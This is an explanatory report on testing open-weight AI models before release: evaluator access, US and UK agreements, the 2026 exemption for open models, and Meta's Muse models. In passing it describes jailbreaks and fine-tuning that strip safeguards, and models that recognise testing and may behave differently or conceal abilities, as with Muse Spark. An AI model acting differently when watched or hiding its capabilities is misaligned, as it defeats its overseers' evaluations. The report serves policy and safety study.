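# Testing open-weight AI models before release: what access governments and outside evaluators get

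## What testing before release means for a model anyone can download

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects other software to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and code, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes in a joint publication by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

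Open weights let a hospital or a bank use a model without sending its data to the developer, and they let researchers study a model they could not afford to train. They also make the model available to people who want to use it for attacks. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, which requires someone to test the models.

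Evaluators test for a few dangerous capabilities. They measure whether a model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and how much it would help someone without expert training make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon. Tests of autonomy measure how long and complicated a task the model can finish without human direction, and sometimes whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, by trying to bypass them.

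In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. According to NIST, it was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025. A more recent NIST page calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, according to the US Department of Commerce, include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of American and adversary systems, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when it signed agreements with three more companies. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute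 (UK AISI). Third-party evaluators, which are part of neither the developer nor a government, include METR, which specialises in autonomous behaviour, and Apollo Research, which has tested models for deception.

### Three moments for testing

An evaluator can test an open-weight model before any release, while it is available only as an online service, or after the developer publishes the weights.

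Before any model is released, the evaluator depends on the developer for access, and the developer can still respond to a bad result by delaying the launch, training the model further, offering it only as a hosted service or withholding it. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a defined level of help with biological weapons, and staging or restricting the release of a model whose risks are tolerable only with precautions.

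The earlier a developer gets test results, the more it can fix. It can still train a model to refuse harmful requests late in the process, but users can undo that kind of safeguard most easily. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered hazardous material out of the data before training began. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to later acquiring hazardous biological capabilities than methods applied after the main training run did. A developer who learns of such a capability a week before launch would have to retrain the model from the start to use this method.

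Offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights creates a second opportunity for testing. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later, after what it said was a period of safety evaluation and hardening, as IlSoftware.it reported in *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe a staged release in which vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, the API followed, and the weights came last.

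When a developer offers a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, an outside evaluator needs only a customer's account to test it. The evaluator can reach the model only through any filters the service applies, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. A bad result can still postpone or stop the weight release, and the developer can repair the hosted version in the meantime. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends staged release because developers can watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans while they still control the model. Revising those plans will be harder for a developer who has already promised the weights by a certain date.

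After the weights are released, evaluators can examine the model as closely as they like, but whatever they find, they can no longer withhold it or recall copies already downloaded. GLM-5.3 is an example of this too. CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later, about a month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and reported that the same attacks failed against its own, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

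A warning that comes after release still has some use. Software maintainers can speed up repairs, companies can decide not to deploy the model, and the developer can improve its next one. Hosting platforms can also take the files down, although NTIA observed that people who have already downloaded the weights can share them in other ways. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls distribution.

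### Why the weight release matters most

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing the model. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the model had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models.

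Safeguards tested before release may not stay in place once someone downloads the model. A user who runs it on their own machine can leave out external safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers. They can also reverse safeguards that come from training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse these techniques in recent studies. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data produces safeguards that take more fine-tuning to undo. However, Casper and colleagues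 caution that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that a model that never learned a dangerous subject can still work from a textbook the user supplies.

Few users need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because one competent team can do it and upload the altered model for everyone else to download. An evaluation covers the version the evaluator tested, and nobody checks the altered versions before people use them. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

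This argument has limits. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware (GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters), so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Closed models are vulnerable too, since users trick them with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks) and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but a closed developer can still notice abuse and cut off the abuser. And a release that only matches what people can already get elsewhere adds little risk, so Tse and colleagues, like NTIA, want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the difference that a particular release makes.

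Testing an open-weight model only as shipped measures the wrong thing, or at least not enough. If an evaluator asks the model for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the evaluator has learned about a safeguard that a determined user will remove. The US government's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which NTIA took from a 2023 executive order, already allowed for this. Roughly, it covered models that people "could easily" modify to show dangerous capabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. Tse and colleagues likewise say that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that evaluators get closer to the upper bound by tampering with the model themselves. They can fine-tune it on harmful material, edit its weights or interfere with its internal processing, and then run the capability tests again.

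Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against their own four criteria for testing such models. One family met all four, and most met none. Neither count would include unpublished tests.

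### What access consists of

"Early access" can mean anything from a few days with a chat interface to a month with the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. It sorts access to the model into three levels, by depth.

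| Depth | What the evaluator can do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers; in fuller versions, also read the model's raw reasoning, switch off filters and query a version without refusal training | Finding capabilities and jailbreaks that prompting can bring out; unreliable for hidden flaws |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | A more dependable estimate of the most the model can do, from fewer samples |
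| White-box | Also read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune it towards any chosen objective | Finding behaviour that prompting misses entirely, including a model's concealment of its abilities |

Developers can decide separately how much access to give an evaluator and whether to leave the safeguards on. An evaluator with only API access can still learn a good deal from a version that does not refuse requests, and The Decoder reports that developers give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. For an open-weight model, such a version approximates what users will have once they remove the refusals. It does not show what the model could do after training on specialist material. To test that, the evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model or a copy of the weights. An evaluator with only black-box access before an open release therefore has less access than the public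 will have on release day.

Closed developers have a reason to limit deep access, which Charnock and colleagues warn could help someone copy a model's design or even recover its weights. That reason is much weaker for a developer who plans to publish the weights in a few weeks, though an early leak would still deprive the developer of the decision about release.

Access to information covers what the training data contained, how the developer will deploy the model, what the developer's own tests found and which safeguards it has built. An evaluator who knows that the developer removed certain topics from the training data can check whether the removal worked, and one who has read the developer's test reports can look for gaps in them. Charnock and colleagues do not think that one kind of access makes up for another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find by prompting, however much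 the evaluator knows about the training data, and many documents are of little use to someone with five days to read them.

Charnock and colleagues group the time outside evaluators get with a model into categories that run from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual periods were often much shorter. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's closed models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those testing Sonnet 4.5 included UK AISI and Apollo Research. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, but they worked from public documents and may have missed private arrangements.

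With three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or repeat a run that failed. Too little time therefore tends to produce false reassurance, since an evaluator who has not drawn out a capability may conclude that the model lacks it. Longer periods also have drawbacks. They tie up the developer's staff and can delay a launch, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend a month on a version that is never released. About two weeks, or roughly ten business days, passed between GLM-5.3's debut and the release of its weights. That is half the period set out in the European code, and Z.ai had to do its own testing in the same time.

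Once a model's weights are public, evaluators can test it without anyone's permission or a launch deadline. They can fine-tune the model, inspect its internals, and publish whatever they find. Developers of closed models seldom allow this much. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* describes the fine-tuning and inspection that commercial APIs permit as very limited, and Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried white-box testing on a closed model.

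Evaluators do need hardware. In February 2026 NIST looked for companies that could quickly get newly released open-weight models running for CAISI, as Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. Evaluators may also need the developer's help, because a download rarely includes the training data or the results of the company's own tests.

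## US and UK agreements for early access, and the US exemption for open models

The US and UK governments get early access to models by agreement with developers, and neither can require a developer to hand over a model before release. The agreements grew out of promises that companies made at two international summits.

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments and companies there backed a statement that gave governments a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for serious risks to national security and public safety. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk, but neither its government nor any Chinese developer backed the statement on testing.

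At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer now called Z.ai. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them. They also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and "home governments", and to explain how outsiders take part in the assessments, "if at all". A company could keep these promises without letting anyone outside test a model early. Zhipu's home government is China's, so the commitments did not entitle American or British testers to evaluate its models.

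Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that UK AISI still could not test most of the leading companies' models before release. That August, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release.

### What CAISI's agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their agreements to match the priorities in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The article concludes that every major American frontier lab now takes part, but the five companies do not include Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights.

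Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before the public can use them, often with safeguards reduced or removed. It can also assess them after deployment and carry out related research. Experts from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the test questions are sensitive, such as those about weapons.

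CAISI's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations may include tests done after release, because NIST gave it directly after a sentence about testing both before and after release. The number completed before a launch could therefore be well below 40. NIST did not state how many days CAISI gets with a model, or whether CAISI may fine-tune the model or hold a copy of the weights. For an open-weight model, these details determine how useful early access is. The announcement does not limit the agreements to closed models.

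The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Members of Congress had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed when Tom's Hardware reported on the agreements. Still, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement even as the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and the two fought in court.

### British access and American consent

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers to get models before deployment. Britain has no developer of comparable size, so the institute needs cooperation from foreign companies and, as it learned in September 2026, from their government.

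That month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that it had not had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations could use the model. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the request was made because the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

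In the same letter, de Zoete wrote that UK AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official quoted by Mint described the request as the policy for every new frontier model. Both statements can be true if American testers went first. But for an institute with a week or two per model, waiting its turn could use up most of the time before launch.

The White House withdrew the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to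 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A request like this can keep a closed model from British testers for as long as the developer complies, but it can keep an open-weight model from them only until its release.

### The executive order of June 2026

The CAISI agreements let each company and the centre decide which models to test. In June 2026 President Trump set up a second, more formal route by executive order, after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

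The text appears as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to build two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cyber work, decides which models cross it. The other was a voluntary framework for developers, who could use it in three steps:

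1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, among others, can strengthen their defences early.

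The 30 days in the American order run up to the model's release to trusted partners, so the public might get it some time later. News reports, including Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026), described the 30 days as running up to public release. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the longest period in the order is roughly the shortest that is appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice.

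The order's benchmark and threshold cover only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the administration to put Commerce's AI specialists at the centre of the testing instead.

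Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky if safety concerns came up afterwards.

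Under the order, a model qualifies based on what it can do in cyber operations. The order does not mention open weights, so an open-weight model could qualify as easily as a closed one. The framework introduced the exemption for open models.

### Three accounts of the exemption

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it privately with AI companies, and unnamed people then told reporters at three outlets how it treated open models.

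News reports differed on which open models the US exemption covers. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported an exemption for open models made by American companies. Bloomberg's story, published in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, was about Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, POLITICO, 2026) described an exemption for open models in general.

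| Account | American open models | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Ramkumar (Wall Street Journal) | Exempt | Outside by implication, since the framework asks only for closed American models |
| The Straits Times (Bloomberg) | Exempt by implication, since the story goes on to speak of open-weight models as a class | Exempt, as officials told American companies |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues (POLITICO) | Exempt | Exempt, as part of the general exemption |

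The three accounts are consistent. If the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, as Ramkumar reported, it excludes every open model, regardless of country of origin. But the accounts corroborate one another less than three separate reports normally would, because they all rely on anonymous descriptions of one policy and probably of one meeting.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* carried a Bloomberg report that senior officials discussed the pre-release tests again later in the autumn, at a meeting of Trump's AI task force, and still described them as voluntary. As of early December 2026, no public text of the framework is known, nor any report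 that the exemption has changed. Without the text, outsiders cannot check how the framework defines an open model, or whether the exemption applies to a model that its developer first offers only as a hosted service.

### What the exemption changes

An American company might train two models with equally strong cyber capabilities, then plan to sell access to one and publish the weights of the other. Under the framework as reported, the government would ask to see only the first, for up to 30 days, even though the second is the one the company could not withdraw or repair after a bad result.

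The company could still show the second model to the government. OpenAI has published open weights and has an agreement with CAISI, and nothing NIST has announced would stop them from testing an open-weight model early. A developer without an agreement can ask CAISI for one or hire a third-party evaluator. The exemption therefore removes one route to early testing for American open models, along with the expectation that developers will use it. It also removes the stage at which trusted partners get the model first. That stage would arguably help defenders most when the weights are about to be released.

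How much the exemption reduces testing depends on where the threshold for "state-of-the-art" lies. The best open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. If the term means close to the best model available, an open model that trails the leaders would fall outside the framework even without an exemption, however dangerous it became. If the NSA has instead set a fixed level of capability, open models will reach it some time after closed ones do, and from then on whether the government asks to test them will depend on the exemption. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and the White House might interpret the phrase differently, and that Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, might not have to submit models at all.

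The exemption changes very little for Chinese models. No Chinese developer is known to have given a foreign government early access, and a voluntary American programme was unlikely to persuade one to start. CAISI can still test such models after release, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 six weeks after the White House meeting. Bloomberg's headline about Chinese models being "spared US tests" is therefore easy to misread.

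Most open models are therefore left with testing after release, which depends on CAISI, an organisation with little money and unsettled leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. AP also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. However, the centre did publish its GLM-5.3 assessment in September.

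Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Anyone with the hardware can repeat an evaluation of a public model, which gives some protection against altered findings, but outsiders cannot check a government test of an unreleased model this way.

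### The dispute over the exemption

Supporters of open models in Washington mainly cite competition with China. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese labs have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, partly because American companies release theirs too irregularly for customers to plan around. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". If the government reviewed American open models before release but could not do the same for Chinese ones, only American developers would be delayed.

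That delay would be small, because the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, and a developer could run its own safety tests during that time. The Manhattan Institute, which wants many more American open models, also wants them tested before release. It proposes that AI companies get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passes independent risk evaluations. A predictable review might fit that schedule well.

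A capability threshold already limits testing to the strongest models, so the exemption affects only open models strong enough to cross it. This weakens another possible defense of the exemption, that open models lag behind and a government with few testers has reason to start with the most capable systems. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, but that gap may not last. Bloomberg described a wave of Chinese open systems that rival the top American products, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

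Some technology executives, including Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models are good for AI's long-term development and help improve its security. They may well be right about the years after a release, but that does not mean attackers and defenders should get a model on the same day. The order's stage for trusted partners was meant to give defenders time to prepare before attackers got the model.

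Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the critic most directly opposed to the exemption. He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and proprietary models, and Bloomberg called the decision a setback for him. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would gain from rules that slowed open models down. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it. A better objection is that such a rule would be hard to apply abroad. Congress could bind American developers, but a Chinese company could still publish weights from China, and users could still download them. Cairncross objects to mandatory rules of any kind. He said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and would be obsolete 48 hours after it came through the process. Such rapid obsolescence would count more against detailed rules written into law than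 against a duty to give testers access to a model, since testers can change their tests as often as they like.

Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the White House meeting and asked him to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. In the passage that Reuters quotes, the senators warn against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. Supporters of the exemption share this worry. The senators concluded that testing needs a firm legal basis, but in the quoted passage they don't specify whether the law should cover open weights.

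*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations on the left and right, led by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies. Officials had shown the framework to a selected group that generally did not include smaller and open-source developers. Developers of open models are therefore exempt from rules that most of them have not read, and they cannot tell what would bring a future model under those rules. The government has a fair reason to keep the cyber benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the White House could publish the rules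 on who submits what, and when, without revealing the tests.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Meta and Nvidia publish open weights, so the accord might have brought back some of the outside scrutiny that the framework left out.

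The companies agreed mostly to scrutiny of their own procedures. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models, during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended access to technical systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, outside auditors assess them independently, and a committee of independent board members reviews the audits and enforces fixes. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

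The law firms Baker Botts and Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) mention no separate treatment of open weights. If there is none, Meta and Nvidia would have to apply the controls to their open models too, at least during training. Controls on deployment would have much less effect once the weights are public. The accord also gives the government no access to models before release. An auditor might establish, without running any tests itself, that Meta tests its models for cyber capabilities and acts on the results.

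The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. None of the dates the White House announced concerns the release of weights.

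## Meta: from Llama to Muse Glimmer

Meta signed the White House accord but is not on the list of companies with CAISI agreements. There is no public record of a government institute testing any Meta model before release. The outside testers Meta has described are private organisations, and they worked on Muse Spark, whose weights Meta was not publishing at the time.

### The Llama models

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model, in July 2024, and those of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. For Llama 3.1, it reported experiments on uplift, which is how much a model helps someone compared with internet search alone. Meta employees attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model, and pairs of participants wrote fictitious plans for chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant benefit from the model. For Llama 4, it again reported its own tests.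 Participants in such experiments use the model early, but the experiments are a weaker check than an independent evaluation because the developer designs them and decides what to publish.

Meta endorsed the Bletchley statement on government testing in November 2023, but no public record shows that the US or British institute had access to Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 4 before Meta released the weights. Government institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 after its release. Meta could have arranged earlier access privately, though it would have had good reason to mention it.

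By the summer of 2025, Meta's commitment to open weights was weakening. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026.

### Meta's rules for withholding a model

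Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework, on the day it launched Muse Spark. The new safety rules cover catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of human control over AI. Meta said the rules applied to all its frontier models, whether it released them openly, through an API or as closed products.

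Meta describes threat scenarios for each area. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological work. A release counts as high risk if it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Meta must then withhold the model until it has put safeguards in place and checked that they reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

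The rating therefore applies to a particular release and depends on its safeguards. Meta could rate the same model as moderate while serving it from its own computers and as high once anyone could download it. Meta's executives decide the rating. For Muse Spark, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk led the decision on whether the model crossed a threshold.

### Who tested Muse Spark

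Meta published its account of the tests, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model substantially outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower, partly because Muse Spark was well behind its rivals. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with a reported 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

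Apollo Research tested the model for Meta and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which worries evaluators because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found that the awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. In Meta's own tests, the model expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones.

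Going by those figures, evaluators who keep their test questions private, as government institutes can, have an advantage. But private questions may not be enough, since Apollo got its result on its own internal tests. Meta also acknowledged that behaviour alone could not rule out a model clever enough to adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible.

A team of external human testers also tried to get around the model's refusals and found a handful of jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in its assistant, Meta AI, before the launch. This is the clearest known case in which outsiders' early access to a Meta model led to a fix. These fixes were to a hosted product, though, so some might not carry over to downloaded weights.

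Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, may have been a third outside tester. Its benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 1.2% or less against three rival models. Meta compared Muse Spark with "the other models GraySwan evaluated", which suggests that Gray Swan ran the test itself. It is unclear whether the test took place before the launch.

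Academics contributed tests without getting access to the model. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's scientists used PropensityBench, a set of tests the university's researchers developed with the company Scale AI. Meta ran the tests and interpreted the results. An outside benchmark makes it harder for a developer to choose only questions that suit its model, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company look for problems the benchmark misses.

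Meta designed its own tests for a model that people would use only through Meta AI. It measured refusals on the complete hosted system, which rejected 98.0% of the requests in one set of hazardous biology questions and 99.4% in a set about chemical agents. Its safeguards included monitoring for users who repeatedly tried to misuse the system. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced experts develop new kinds of biological weapons, until a later form of release required one.

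These were reasonable choices for a closed model. Meta tested a version without safety training to estimate the most the model could do. But the low final rating depended on safeguards that Meta could operate only while it kept the weights private.

### The agreement with CAISI

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for security review. The New York Times first reported this, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report. Meta was by then the only major US developer not to have agreed to such reviews, as the other five had signed with CAISI. The separate 30-day review under Trump's executive order did not exist yet.

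Meta apparently intended to join. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) seems to take its title from the company's reply. As of early December 2026, there is no known report that Meta has signed. NIST publicly announced the May 2026 agreements, so its silence about Meta suggests, but does not prove, that no agreement exists.

The government seems to have since lost interest in Meta's open models. Six weeks after the Times story, officials told developers that the new framework would exempt open-weight models. A CAISI agreement could still matter for Meta's open models, because the largest of them began as a closed model. If CAISI had been testing Meta's closed models in the summer of 2026, it could have examined that model, Muse Spark 1.2, weeks before the public could download it.

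### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. It is designed for AI agents that run on a user's own computer. It was Meta's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained Glimmer on data generated by its Muse Spark models and compressed it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it fits on a single consumer graphics card. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify and sell it with few conditions.

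The model card, a document that developers publish to describe a model, contains a short safety assessment. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, from Unsloth, a maker of software for running and fine-tuning open models, reproduces the assessment. Meta judged that Glimmer was not "Frontier AI" under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated all three risks as moderate or lower. Meta based the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer and inferred the other two from Muse Spark's ratings, reasoning that Glimmer was the weaker model.

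The table compares Glimmer's percentage scores on the chemical and biological tests with those of two open models of similar size (Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen) and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. The last column gives the scores Meta reported in April for Muse Spark. Higher scores mean greater capability.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
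| Molecular biology tasks (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogen tasks (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
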